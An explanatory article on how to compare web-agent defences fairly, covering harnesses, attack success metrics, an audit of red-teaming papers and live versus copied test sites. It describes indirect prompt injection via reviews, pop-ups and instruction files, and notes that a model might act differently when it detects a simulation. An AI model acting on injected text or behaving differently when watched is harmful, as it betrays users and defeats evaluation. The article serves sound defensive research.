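# Reproducibility and open release in web-agent safety research: what is needed to compare defences fairly

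## What is being compared when two defences for a web agent are compared?

A web agent is a language model that reads web pages and acts in a browser to carry out a user's task. It can search a shop, fill in a form, post in a forum or change a setting in an account where the user has already logged in. Because the agent reads text that strangers wrote and acts with the user's authority, a hostile page can misdirect it. A defence is any change to the model, the software around it or the agent's permissions that aims to reduce unsafe actions. Researchers have proposed many defences, and their papers usually report a percentage, most often the share of attacks that succeeded. That percentage depends on more than the defence, so comparing the percentages from two papers may not show which defence is better.

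### One run of a web agent

Suppose a user asks an agent how long the guarantee on a certain kettle lasts. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, passes this request to the model along with standing instructions and a list of possible actions. The harness opens the shop's page and gives it to the model as a text outline of links, buttons and paragraphs, a screenshot, or both. The model outputs some reasoning and one action, such as a click on "Product details". The harness carries out the click and passes the page that the site returns to the model. This loop continues until the model outputs an answer or the run reaches the harness's step limit. The full record of observations, outputs, actions and results is called the run's trajectory.

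In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed 40 papers and 68 popular open-source projects and found four common stages: interpreting the goal, perceiving the page, planning, and executing the action. Projects implement these stages differently. In 85.0% of them, a language model first rewrites the user's request as a structured goal, while the rest pass the request on unchanged. About two thirds can describe the page as text, 39.8% can use screenshots, and some can do both.

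Now suppose the kettle's page carries customer reviews, and one reviewer has added a sentence asking AI agents to put a tea towel in the basket. The model receives this sentence in the same stream of text as the guarantee terms, just before it produces its next action. If that action adds a tea towel to the basket, the reviewer has redirected the agent. The reviewer's sentence is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in content that the agent reads and meant to make it act against the user's wishes.

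The problem is different when the harm comes from the user's request rather than the web page, because the agent should then refuse the task. *SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 250 harmful requests of this kind with a similar safe one, and found that an agent running on GPT-4o completed 34.7% of the harmful ones. A filter that removes instructions from product reviews would not have changed that figure.

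An agent can also break a rule without being attacked. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tests for this with 375 office-style tasks and 3,057 policy templates, and gives full credit for a task only if the agent also followed the policies. The same kind of mistake can appear in tests of attacks. Wu and colleagues included cases with no injected text, such as a course-selection form with an out-of-place credit-card field, and counted an attack as successful if the agent filled in the field. For SeeAct, an open-source agent, the attack success rate was 50.00% without injected text and 49.37% with it. A defence that detects injected text would have had nothing to detect in the cases without it.

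### Attack success, utility and the threat model

A threat model specifies who attacks, what they control, what they know and what they want. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, clearly define one for Baya, an agent that writes a complete program for the user's task before it touches the live site. They assume that website operators and model providers are honest, and that attackers are third parties such as reviewers, forum users and advertisers. The attacker wants the agent to perform operations outside the user's task. Attacks that only corrupt the task's outcome are out of scope. An attack that makes Baya add an unrequested tea towel to the basket would therefore count, but a fake review that leads it to report the wrong guarantee period would not. Any success rate from their tests applies only to attacks within this scope.

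The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. With $N$ cases, and $y_j$ equal to 1 if the attack in case $j$ succeeds and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_j .$$

The comparison depends on the rule that sets $y_j$. For example, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses "ASR" for the share of harmful user requests that an agent attempts, whether or not it finishes them.

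Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, with or without an attack present. It has to be reported alongside the ASR, since an agent that does nothing has an ASR of zero. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agents that edit files and other work products, contains a similar case. Moving the model GPT-5.3 Codex to a different harness cut its ASR from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the agent also rarely made the harmless edits in the new harness, and a score that combines safe behaviour with useful work was 0.6%. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) criticises most published evaluations for omitting how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour.

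### Eight inputs to one score

An ASR or a utility figure is the output of an experiment with eight inputs.

| Input | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Model snapshot | A dated, named version of the model. Some sit behind a closed API (paid remote access to a model whose weights and serving software outsiders cannot inspect). Others are open-weight: anyone can download, store and run the parameters. |
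| Harness | Standing instructions, form of the page observation, available actions, step limit |
| Environment | The websites, accounts and stored data |
| Task set | The legitimate jobs that the agent receives, or the harmful requests where the user is the attacker |
| Attack | The attacker's content, its location, and the attempt budget (tries per test case before the case counts as resisted). A static attack uses the same fixed texts against every defence; an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence under test. |
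| Defence | The change under test, with its settings |
| Scorer | The program, language model or person that decides whether a task or an attack succeeded, and the rule for deciding |
| Number of runs | How many times each case runs |

Write $S(d, x)$ for the score of defence $d$ when the other seven inputs are $x$. One paper reports $S(A, x)$ and another reports $S(B, x')$. The gap between them splits into two parts:

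$$S(A,x) - S(B,x') = \underbrace{[S(A,x) - S(B,x)]}_{\text{defence effect}} + \underbrace{[S(B,x) - S(B,x')]}_{\text{set-up effect}}$$

The reader wants to know the defence effect. The set-up effect is the change in defence B's score when B moves from one laboratory's set-up to the other's, and it does not depend on defence A. It is zero if the seven other inputs are the same in both laboratories, but if they differ, somebody has to measure it.

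The harness can have a large effect on how well an agent resists attacks, even when the model stays the same. Wu and colleagues ran six harnesses with seven models each and computed a defence success rate, the share of attacks that the agent resisted among cases it was able to carry out. With GPT-4o, the rate was 83.79% for the harness Agent-E and 42.89% for Skyvern 2.0, a gap of about 41 points. These rates cover somewhat different sets of tasks, because across all models Agent-E could handle 61.33% of the cases and Skyvern 2.0 could handle 85.25%. Wu and colleagues checked whether this mattered by relabelling the excluded cases in the most extreme ways, and the harness still had a clear statistical effect.

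Other measurements of the harness's effect vary in size. In *ClawSafety* (2026), changing the scaffold raised the attack success rate (ASR) of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 40.0% to 48.6%, while *HarnessRisk* (2026) reports more than fourfold changes for a single model. The choice of model matters about as much. In *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, two models in the same harness both passed 97.2% of matched harmless tasks, but their ASRs differed by 39.3 points.

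Subtracting a fixed amount for each harness or model would not correct for these differences, at least for the agents Wu and colleagues tested, because their results show that harness and model interact. In Skyvern 2.0, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted far more attacks than GPT-4o (77.59% against 42.89%), but in Agent-E it resisted fewer (75.19% against 83.79%). The ranking of two defences could also reverse between set-ups. In that case the defence effect depends on $x$, and we can only say which defence is better for a specified set-up.

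The location of the attack text can have a similar effect on its own. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as tool-using agents, without a browser, and placed identical attack text in either a tool's output or its description. The task, harness and success rule stayed the same. Gemini-3-Flash's ASR rose from 8.8% with the text in the output to 74.6% with it in the description, while GPT-4.1's fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 changed order. Some of these reversals are probably between near-ties, because a few models with very large swings account for much of the danger that an output-only test misses, and the median model's worst case was only 1.4 points above its output-only score. The effectiveness of the defences in the study also depended on location. Repeating the user's instruction to the model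 helped a good deal against text in tool outputs but much less against text in tool descriptions.

Chow and colleagues' evaluation of Baya shows why defences should be compared with equal inputs. Baya works through a documented programming interface that the researchers built for each test site. It completed 77.8% of legitimate tasks, while an ordinary agent that only clicks and types completed 55.1%. When the researchers gave the ordinary agent the same interface and the same site-specific guidance, it completed 66.7%. About half of the 22.7-point gap therefore came from the interface and guidance, which leaves 11.1 points to attribute to Baya's method of planning in advance.

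The Baya paper's overview table makes a less careful comparison. It lists Baya's task completion rate of 77.8% beside 75.3% for Untrusted Content Masking, a rival defence that hides untrusted parts of the page from the main model. Baya's figure is an average over four websites and three models, while the rival's comes from one website and one model, as a footnote partly explains. On that website, with the same main model, Baya completed 92.9% of tasks, so the gap is 17.6 points rather than 2.5. Here the mismatch made the researchers' own system look worse, but there is no reason to expect that in general.

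### An invented example: 5% against 12%

Suppose one paper reports an ASR of 5% for defence A and another reports 12% for defence B. They use the same websites, tasks, scorer and number of runs, but differ in three inputs. The first paper uses an older model snapshot, a text-only harness and a static attack with one try per case. The second uses a newer snapshot, a harness with screenshots and an attacker with ten tries per case.

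| | First paper's set-up | Second paper's set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 5% | not measured |
| Defence B | not measured | 12% |

A ranking needs two numbers from the same column, and each column has one. The published figures are compatible with any of these:

- B scores 2% in the first set-up and A scores 30% in the second. B is better in both.
- B scores 9% in the first and A scores 7% in the second. A is better in both.
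- B scores 9% in the first and A scores 30% in the second. Each defence wins in its own paper's set-up.

None of these requires unusual conditions. An increase in A from 5% to 30% is smaller than the difference Wu and colleagues measured between two harnesses with the same model.

It would help somewhat if both papers also reported the ASR with no defence. Suppose it was 8% in the first set-up and 60% in the second. Then A removed 3 points out of 8 and B removed 48 out of 60, so B would look like the stronger defence. But we still wouldn't know how either defence performs in the other's set-up, and A might also have brought the 60% down to 7%. Comparing them requires running A in the second set-up or B in the first.

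### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Whether anybody can do that depends on what the papers' authors released, and there are standard words for the different degrees of checking. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes a large share of computing research, awards badges to papers whose results have held up. Its reviewer course, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, defines repeatability as a researcher's ability to reliably repeat their own computation. For checks by outsiders, ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives the current wording:

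- Results Reproduced means "Different team, same experimental setup". An independent group gets the same result with the author's own artifacts, which are digital objects such as software, scripts and datasets.
- Results Replicated means "Different team, different experimental setup". An independent group gets the same result with artifacts that it developed entirely on its own.

ACM swapped these two words in 2020 to match other sciences, so older computing papers may use them the other way round. "The same result" need not be identical. The superseded version of ACM's policy, *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), requires agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment and does not change the paper's main claims.

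A fair comparison of two defences needs the middle degree, reproduction. Repeatability is necessary but far from sufficient. Wu and colleagues ran their full benchmark three times with two of the models and found an average standard deviation of only 1.73 points, but changing the harness in the same study moved the result by 41 points. Replication is the stronger test of whether a finding holds in general, but if a second team rebuilds defence B from its description and B does badly, nobody can tell whether the defence or the rebuild is at fault. With the original artifacts, the second team can first confirm B's published score in B's own set-up, then move B into the set-up where A ran, changing nothing else.

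Chow and colleagues compared Baya with Untrusted Content Masking on only one of their four test sites, GitLab, because the released masking rules cover none of the others. Another defence, ceLLMate, relies on security policies for each website, and its release has none for their test sites. They left ceLLMate out rather than write the policies themselves, because they would then no longer have been testing the published system.

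## Can outsiders reproduce the published results?

For attacks on agents, the most direct evidence comes from *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), an audit of six red-teaming papers, which report attacks made to find a system's weaknesses. The papers cover web agents and computer-use agents, which operate a whole desktop as well as a browser. For each paper, Saban checked whether outsiders can still access the model behind the headline attack success rate (ASR), whether the authors released the attack text or the model that wrote it, and what ASR a hand-written approximation of the attack reaches on newer models.

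### Saban's audit of six papers

Two of the papers automate the attacker. RL-Hammer, by Wen and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, and *MUZZLE*, by Syros, Rose and colleagues (2026), searches for working attacks on web agents. Three are benchmarks: *WASP*, by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), *RedTeamCUA*, by Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025), and TRAP, short for *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*. In the sixth, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) attack agents through pop-up windows. Saban's main entries are below. "Legacy" means the provider still offered the model in April 2026 as an older product.

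| Paper | Headline ASR | Model still available? | Attack text released? | Approximation on newer models | Reproducible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 98% on GPT-4o, 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | legacy / no | no | 0 of 40 | only via attacker model |
| WASP | 58.3% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | no | 0 of 40 | no |
| TRAP | 25% over six models, 13% on GPT-5 | mixed | no | 0 of 40 | partial |
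| RedTeamCUA | 42.9% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | current / no | no | none made | no |
| MUZZLE | "high" | mixed | no | 0 of 2 | partial |
| Pop-ups | 86% on GPT-4o | legacy | partial | 1 of 30 | partial |

The three "0 of 40" entries refer to the same 40 runs. Saban wrote ten attack templates from the papers' prose descriptions and tried them on two tasks with two models, about four runs per template. The pop-up figure comes from a different benchmark, VPI-Bench, whose test pages Saban ran on the newer models.

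Saban concludes that four of the six papers combine a retired model with unreleased attack text, which would mean their numbers can never be fully reproduced. He doesn't name the four, but they are presumably WASP, TRAP, RedTeamCUA and MUZZLE, because he treats RL-Hammer as a separate fifth case and lists the pop-up text as partly released. Only WASP has a plain "no" in both columns.

That row is wrong about the attack text. Evtimov and colleagues print their attack templates in the paper and link to their code. *WASP*'s conference page also gives a public link to the code and data, and it describes the injections as human-written, so there was no optimised text to withhold. The obstacle to reproducing the results is that Anthropic has retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But *WASP* also covers GPT-4o, which the audit lists as available, so an outsider could rerun that part. With GPT-4o reading pages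 as text, the attacks diverted the agent in 32.1% of cases.

The RedTeamCUA row has a similar problem. The *RedTeamCUA* project page (2026) shows the attack template and links to the evaluation data. Saban is also inconsistent about the models, writing in one section that Anthropic retired the whole Claude 3 family and in an appendix that both of RedTeamCUA's target models are still accessible. Either way, at least one target was available.

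Syros and colleagues state that MUZZLE's code is public and that the full paper includes snapshots of the attacks, so at least some of the attack text is available. Saban's own entry for TRAP lists its targets as only partly unavailable. TRAP's highest rate, 43%, is for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, so retirement by its provider wouldn't prevent a rerun. Saban refers in his text to a "released attacker model" for RL-Hammer, but his table has "no" in a column that is supposed to cover both attacker models and attack text.

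So none of the four papers clearly fits the description. Saban also makes the broader claim that every published headline ASR above 25% depends on an inaccessible model, unreleased optimised text, or both. The latest version of RedTeamCUA is a counterexample. Liao and colleagues report an ASR of 50% on Claude Opus 4.6, from the same generation as the Claude Sonnet 4.6 that Saban tested, and their template is public. Saban is still right that retiring a model can make a published result impossible for outsiders to reproduce. For example, nobody outside Anthropic can now reproduce WASP's 58.3% figure, even with its full attack text.

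### What the 0 of 140 covers

Saban built a benchmark, CUA-HandCrafted, with eight websites he made himself, 24 multi-step tasks and 56 hand-written attack templates. He reports 793 runs, but 564 used single-step tasks on two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of attacks succeeded in those runs, nearly all by getting the agent to stop early. Only 158 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Saban excludes 18 of these and reports no successful attacks in the remaining 140, with a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the true success rate. By his own breakdown, four of the 140 runs contained no attack, so the count should be 0 of 136, which barely changes the bound.

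The 18 excluded runs matter more. All of them come from one task, in which the agent had to read a bank balance off a page. The scorer checked for $12,450, but partway through the experiment the balance on the page changed to $8,432.67, and correct answers were then counted as failures. In two of the 18 runs, one with each model, a banner claimed that the task was already complete, and the agent stopped without giving a balance. With all 18 runs included, attacks succeeded in 2 of 158 runs, or 1.3%.

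An outdated answer is a good reason to discard a task's utility score, but a weaker reason to discard its attack results, since whether an agent obeyed a banner doesn't seem to depend on the correct balance. Saban calls the exclusion conservative, but it lowers the attack success rate, which favours his main finding. To his credit, he reports both counts in the body of the paper and provides the logs so readers can recount, though the abstract gives only 0 of 140. The raw count, from before the exclusion, is better to quote, and it supports nearly the same conclusion, that these attacks rarely work on these two models in this harness.

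### Why zero on an approximation says little about the original

Write $R(a, m)$ for the ASR of attack text $a$ on model $m$, with everything else equal. A red-teaming paper reports $R(a, m_{\text{old}})$. Saban measured $R(a', m_{\text{new}})$, where $a'$ is his approximation of the text. The gap has two parts:

$$R(a,m_{\text{old}}) - R(a',m_{\text{new}}) = \underbrace{[R(a,m_{\text{old}}) - R(a,m_{\text{new}})]}_{\text{newer model resists more}} + \underbrace{[R(a,m_{\text{new}}) - R(a',m_{\text{new}})]}_{\text{approximation is weaker}}$$

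A zero may mean that the new model resists the original attack completely, or that the approximation of the attack never worked. Distinguishing these explanations requires $R(a, m_{\text{new}})$, the result of the original attack on the new model. For RL-Hammer, Saban's reference list gives an ASR of 72% on GPT-5. That figure, which is missing from the audit's table, suggests that the original attack remained strong on a closer relative of GPT-5.4.

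Running the approximation on the old model would also help, since we could trust it as a stand-in if it scored near the published rate there. Saban had planned this check with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic retired the model first. GPT-4o was still available, but it completed none of the multi-step tasks in his harness, so a zero score from it would have meant little. The same problem affects some of the 40 runs based on the literature. GPT-5.4 never finished the email task within the step limit, and only 28 of the 40 runs paired a model with a task that Saban counts as within the agent's ability.

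A reproduction also has to be compared with a published figure that measures the same thing. WASP's 58.3% is the share of cases in which a language model judged that the agent had been diverted from the user's task. The attacker's final goal was reached in only 6.0% of cases. Saban's rule is closer to the 6.0% measure because it requires the agent to carry out the injected goal. If the WASP-style template had a true success rate of 6%, four independent runs would all fail about 78% of the time.

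In one part of his work, Saban tested the newer models on original attack material, running VPI-Bench's released pages unmodified 25 times with each model. In 6 of the 50 runs, the agent took at least a first step towards the attacker's goal. This happened in 1 of 30 runs with pop-up pages and 5 of 20 with malicious emails or chat messages. Most of these agents then met a real login page and could get no further, so these are attempts rather than completed attacks. The attacks also reach the agent differently from the approximations, through what it sees in a screenshot. Still, this was the only test with unaltered originals, and it produced a clearly non-zero result on the same models that scored zero against the approximations.

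Saban thinks his attacks' zero success rates are mainly due to wording. He suggests that reinforcement learning finds text unlike anything in a model's safety training, while hand-written attacks resemble what the model has learned to reject. He tested this with an automated attacker that searched for text to append to his templates, but that failed too, in all 100 runs. The attacker had only five tries per case, and its feedback was 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without any successes it had no signal to improve on. Saban says the result doesn't bound what a fully trained attacker could do.

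The explanation is plausible for RL-Hammer, but it doesn't fit WASP or RedTeamCUA, whose attacks follow hand-written templates. RedTeamCUA's tasks may explain more. Its users ask the agent to find technical instructions online and carry them out on their computer, so following text on a page is part of the task. Saban's form-filling tasks, by contrast, specify what the agent should type.

Saban's results with coding agents are consistent with this. In a second benchmark, SkillBench, he tested hand-written attacks hidden in instruction files. With the best method, they succeeded in 40 of 40 runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79 of 100 on GPT-5.4. Averaged over the methods he reports, the success rates were 33.3% and 66.8%, respectively. Saban attributes the contrast with the browser results to safety training that covers browsers better than coding tools. He may well be right, but more effort may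 also have gone into the coding attacks. The SkillBench release contains 54 numbered attack methods, of which he reports three for Sonnet 4.6 and six for GPT-5.4. The literature-based browser test used ten templates adapted from other people's descriptions.

### Reruns of commercial-model studies in software engineering

Saban's audit did not include rerunning any original experiment on its original model. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried this in a neighbouring field in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They collected 85 papers reporting experiments with language models, 78 from one leading 2024 conference and 7 from another. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models. Of those 69, 18 appeared to come with complete code and data, and 5 of the 18 could be run.

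The team repeated each of the five experiments up to 30 times, stopping early if the cost reached about $500. They checked whether the published value fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own estimates. Two studies matched partly and three did not match.

Some reruns gave results far from the published ones. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of programs from Python into other languages, but the rerun gave a range of 45.6% to 55.3%. Another paper proposed a method for improving automatic summaries of code. In the rerun, the method still slightly beat its baseline for Java but did worse than the baseline for Python and PHP. This second case is more worrying for anyone comparing defences, because the ranking of the two methods changed as well as their scores. The closest match was for a tool that parses system logs, where 25 of 32 published values fell within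 the expected range.

These mismatches don't show that the original numbers were wrong. In four of the five reruns, Angermeir and colleagues had to use a model version that may not have been the original one, because the original authors hadn't specified it, the released code didn't match the paper, or OpenAI had withdrawn it. They report no such problem for the fifth, the log parser. With five cases this could be a coincidence, but one would expect it if model changes caused much of the disagreement.

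Most of the 85 papers could not be reproduced for reasons unrelated to the model's version. Thirty-five released no code or data, and another 15 released too little to recover the experiment. Eight did not name the model they used. Among the 18 that looked complete, the most common faults were missing files and unspecified versions of supporting software, each affecting six papers. Code errors and withdrawn models each affected five, and some papers had more than one fault. Of these faults, only model withdrawal was specific to commercial models.

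Formal checks gave limited protection. Besides its badges for reproduced results, ACM awards one for reusable artifacts, which reviewers are supposed to give only if the material is complete, working and well documented. A year after the conferences, about half of the papers with this badge did not meet its requirements. Angermeir and colleagues couldn't tell whether these papers had ever met them, because the reviews are not public.

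The causes probably apply to web agents better than the rates do. Web-agent researchers also depend on closed models and many layers of supporting software, and they have more to preserve, including websites, user accounts and the harness. An agent also acts many times in one run, so a small change in the model's behaviour can change the rest of the run. But benchmark papers such as WASP and RedTeamCUA are designed largely for reuse, and they come with more released material than the typical paper in the software-engineering sample. That sample also covers only two conferences, and the team attempted reruns only with OpenAI's models, so a figure like "5 of 69 could run" shouldn't be applied to web-agent papers.

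Cost is unlikely to be the main barrier, at least for small benchmarks. Saban puts one run with a newer model at $0.10 to $0.50. At that price, a single pass through WASP's 84 cases would cost between $8 and $42. Desktop tests can cost much more. Liao and colleagues tested Claude 4 Opus in only one setting because of the expense.

### Outside tests of defences

Researchers have also tested defences that other people built. WASP, by Evtimov and colleagues at Meta, tested OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, which trains a model to give text from tools a lower priority than the user's request. GPT-4o-mini with this defence was diverted in 53.6% of cases, compared with 34.5% in a standard harness without it. The agent's utility under attack also fell, from 75.0% to 29.8%. But the defence works only if page content reaches the model as tool output, so the researchers had to change the harness as well.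 We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of either difference came from the defence.

RedTeamCUA has a cleaner example, in which attacks on OpenAI's computer-use agent Operator succeeded 30.9% of the time with its confirmation requests and safety checks off, and 7.6% with them on, in the same benchmark. Liao and colleagues also tried four other defences, including some designed specifically against injection, and found none adequate. *WAInjectBench*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), tests detectors, which try to flag malicious content before an agent acts on it. Some had moderate to high accuracy when an attack contained explicit instructions or visible changes to an image, but they largely missed attacks that had neither.

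These tests and Chow and colleagues' comparison of Baya with Untrusted Content Masking are useful for checking whether a defence works in a new setting. None of them first recreates the defence's published score in its original set-up, so they are not reproductions in ACM's sense.

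## Should tests run on live websites or on copies?

Saban had built the site where the bank page's balance changed partway through his experiment. Websites that other people run change much more, and researchers cannot prevent or undo the changes. Many benchmark builders have therefore moved their tests to copies, which they can reset to the same starting point for every defence. But copies leave things out, and a defence that works on a copy may fail on the original site.

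### Live websites

The operator of a live website controls its server and database, so a tester can clear the browser's cookies and start a fresh session but can't bring back yesterday's stock levels, search results or forum posts. Two well-known benchmarks of ordinary tasks, WebVoyager (643 tasks on 15 popular sites) and Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks on 136 sites), run on live websites. In the experiments for *WebHarbor* (2026), a suite of website copies, bot detection blocked about 38% of the Online-Mind2Web tasks, and site changes had made 22% of the WebVoyager tasks outdated. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager in *Emergence WebVoyager* and found that ambiguous tasks and differences in how teams run them also make results harder to compare.

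In a security test, blocked tasks can make a defence look better than it is. Suppose that in a fraction $b$ of attacked cases the agent never reaches the hostile content, and the scorer counts these cases as resisted. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = (1-b)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{reached}},$$

where the last term is the attack success rate among cases in which the agent did reach the content. With $b = 0.38$, a rate of 20% would come out as 12.4%. The fraction may also differ between defences, since a defence that slows the agent down or alters its browser could trigger bot detection more often. Blocked cases therefore need a count of their own.

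A tester has three ways to put hostile content in front of an agent on the live web. One is to post it on someone else's site, where real visitors will also see it. Another is to set up a new site and send the agent there, which works only for threat models where the attacker owns a site. The third is to alter the page between the server and the browser. This leaves the site itself unchanged, but it skips the moderation and filtering that a real attacker's post would have to get past, and the agent's later actions still reach the real server.

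Live sites have the consent banners, advertisements and bulk of real pages, but the tasks are less realistic than the sites. Live benchmarks rarely include tasks that require a login, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) notes that one of them, AssistantBench, is limited to tasks whose answers don't change over time.

### Self-hosted sites that reset from a stored image

*WebArena* (2023) set the pattern for most later copies. It uses open-source software of the kind that many real websites run on, filled with data from real counterparts. Each site runs in a container, a bundle of software and data that starts up the same way on any suitable machine. The sites include a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, and there are 812 tasks. The builders wanted to avoid CAPTCHAs and unpredictable changes to content and configuration, which they said obstruct fair comparison between systems over time.

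On a copy, the tester controls the back end and can insert hostile content by logging in as an ordinary user and posting it, or by writing it directly into the database. Posting is slower, but it keeps the test within the threat model because the site's length limits and formatting rules apply. Writing to the database could bypass those limits and let an attacker posing as a product reviewer do things that no real reviewer can.

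*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes how software resets the containers to their initial state, so that if one agent has changed a user's bio, the next agent finds the original. The reset takes about five minutes, and researchers usually do it between agents rather than between tasks. One task can therefore interfere with a later one, so WebArena puts constraints on the order of its tasks.

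Leftover changes to a site are a bigger problem when comparing defences than in ordinary benchmarks, because the defence affects which changes are left over. If an attack on the undefended agent succeeds in case 12 and changes an account setting, that agent starts case 13 from a different state than the defended agent does. Some of the measured difference in case 13 would then come from case 12. Resetting the site before every case removes the problem, but at five minutes per reset, one pass through WASP's 84 cases would need seven hours of resets.

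These copies also have faults. Grinstead (2025), in *Shrinking Visual Web Arena*, examined the forum from VisualWebArena, a successor to WebArena with more images. When he upvoted a post with a score of over 13,000, the score dropped to 1, apparently because the data import included the totals but not the individual votes. This doesn't matter for most tasks, but it would in a test of whether agents trust popular posts more. The forum alone was a 49.8 GB download, which makes results harder to repeat.

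### Rebuilt copies of commercial sites

WebArena's method works only where open-source software exists, so it can't supply a copy of Amazon. Researchers can save a commercial site's pages instead, but then an agent can only follow the path that somebody recorded, as *An Illusion of Progress?* points out. WebHarbor instead provides working imitations of 153 real websites.

Each copy started from a list of tasks it had to support. A coding agent explored the original site, recorded its pages, links and controls, and wrote a self-contained application with a small database and locally stored images. The agent then tried the tasks, added whatever was missing, and tried again. Human reviewers compared the result with the original over two or three rounds of one to two hours each. These reviews seem to have been necessary, since in a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as images that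 didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow interactions. The finished suite has 3,518 tasks, of which 31.8% need a login and 35.6% make changes that persist.

A reset takes 6.7 seconds on average, so a tester can run one before every case. WebHarbor's own tasks are ordinary and involve no attacker, but a tester could add a hostile review through the site's database. The main drawback is that the copies don't reproduce the parts of a site outside the chosen tasks. The builders replaced some features, including interactive maps and live price tickers, with approximations or static stand-ins.

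The WebHarbor team checked copies of WebVoyager's live sites against the originals by comparing four agents' scores on both.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The four agents rank in the same order in both columns. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since two unrelated rankings of four agents would match by chance about 4% of the time (1 in 24). The gaps between agents changed. GPT-5.1 trailed Qwen3-VL-235B by 10.5 points on live sites but only 1.7 on the copies. The team attributes the higher scores on copies to less interference from site changes and access restrictions. That is probably part of the reason, but the live figure for Qwen3-VL-4B also appears in the paper's main results, where it comes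 from earlier work and excludes trials blocked by a CAPTCHA or similar obstacle. If it is the same measurement, blocking can't explain that model's higher score on the copies, and the copies may be easier. The comparison also covers only utility, so it doesn't show whether a ranking by attack success rate would hold on copies.

A copy becomes harder to check as the original site changes. To deal with this, *WebAnything* (2026), another suite of copies with an inventory of 244 sites, compares each copy with a designated historical reference, using a fixed browser and window size. It includes failed pages and missing references in its quality figures instead of dropping the worst cases.

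### Simulated networks of connected services

Many of the actions that worry security researchers involve more than one service, such as when an agent reads an email and then changes something in a shop account. Separate site copies can't test this well. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo* presents Zoo, a simulated web that runs email, identity management, shops, collaboration tools and web analytics on a single network. The tester has full access to the state of every back end and can reset the whole network to the same starting point.

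Hostile content can arrive in Zoo much as it would on the live web. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) left the network itself unmodified and ran its attack tests using Zoo's forum and webmail, where any outsider can write, and six small websites that the researchers added. With full back-end access, a scorer can also check places the agent had no reason to visit for side effects, such as a message sent from a different account.

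Zoo lacks commercial sites and their real content. Its addresses all end in ".zoo", so a capable model could easily tell that it is in a simulation and might act more or less carefully as a result. Zoo also shares some sites with other test environments. The project's code repository, *The Zoo* by bgrins, lists the forum, the shop and the classified-ads site as coming from VisualWebArena. Agreement between results from Zoo and VisualWebArena is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated environments.

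### Copies decay too

A stored copy of a website doesn't change, but it can become impossible to run in full. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used WebArena-Verified, a version of WebArena with repaired scoring, in *WEB$HELL*, a study of browsing interfaces. They could run only 789 of its 812 tasks because the other 23 need a Wikipedia corpus that they couldn't download. They also used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live web pages, and had to drop every question whose source page had become inaccessible or no longer contained the answer, which left 420 questions.

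The loss of 23 tasks is small, since 2.8% of the tasks can move a score by at most 2.8 points. Other losses are larger. In *WAREX*, a paper on a fault-testing tool of the same name, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) ran 660 WebArena tasks and left out those on the map site because of set-up problems. That is almost 19% fewer than the full 812, and the missing tasks are all of one kind. Two papers that both name WebArena as their environment can therefore have tested noticeably different sets of tasks. A list of the task identifiers that ran would let a reader recompute both scores on the tasks they share.

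Some copies also depend on their makers to stay online. REAL, a set of imitations of sites such as Amazon and Uber, is hosted by its makers on the public internet. Testers have nothing to install, but they can't keep the copies running if the host takes them down.

### Changing the environment on purpose

It is hard to measure how much drift affects a score on the live web, because content, layout and access all change together. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated one part of this drift. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The versions of each site have the same tasks and underlying data, and differ only in design, page code and the steps needed to complete a task.

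The tests used small open-weight models. When Qwen-3 VL 8B worked from screenshots with numbered marks on the controls, its success rate ranged from 2.6% on the worst version to 21.4% on the best, a spread of 18.8 points. The spread was only 7.4 or 8.1 points when the same model read the page as text. People succeeded 97.1% of the time on every version.

The spread for text is probably smaller than it looks. Each figure rests on about 300 runs, and if those runs were independent, the best and worst of six equally hard versions would typically differ by around 6 points by chance. The spread of 18.8 points is far too large for chance alone to explain.

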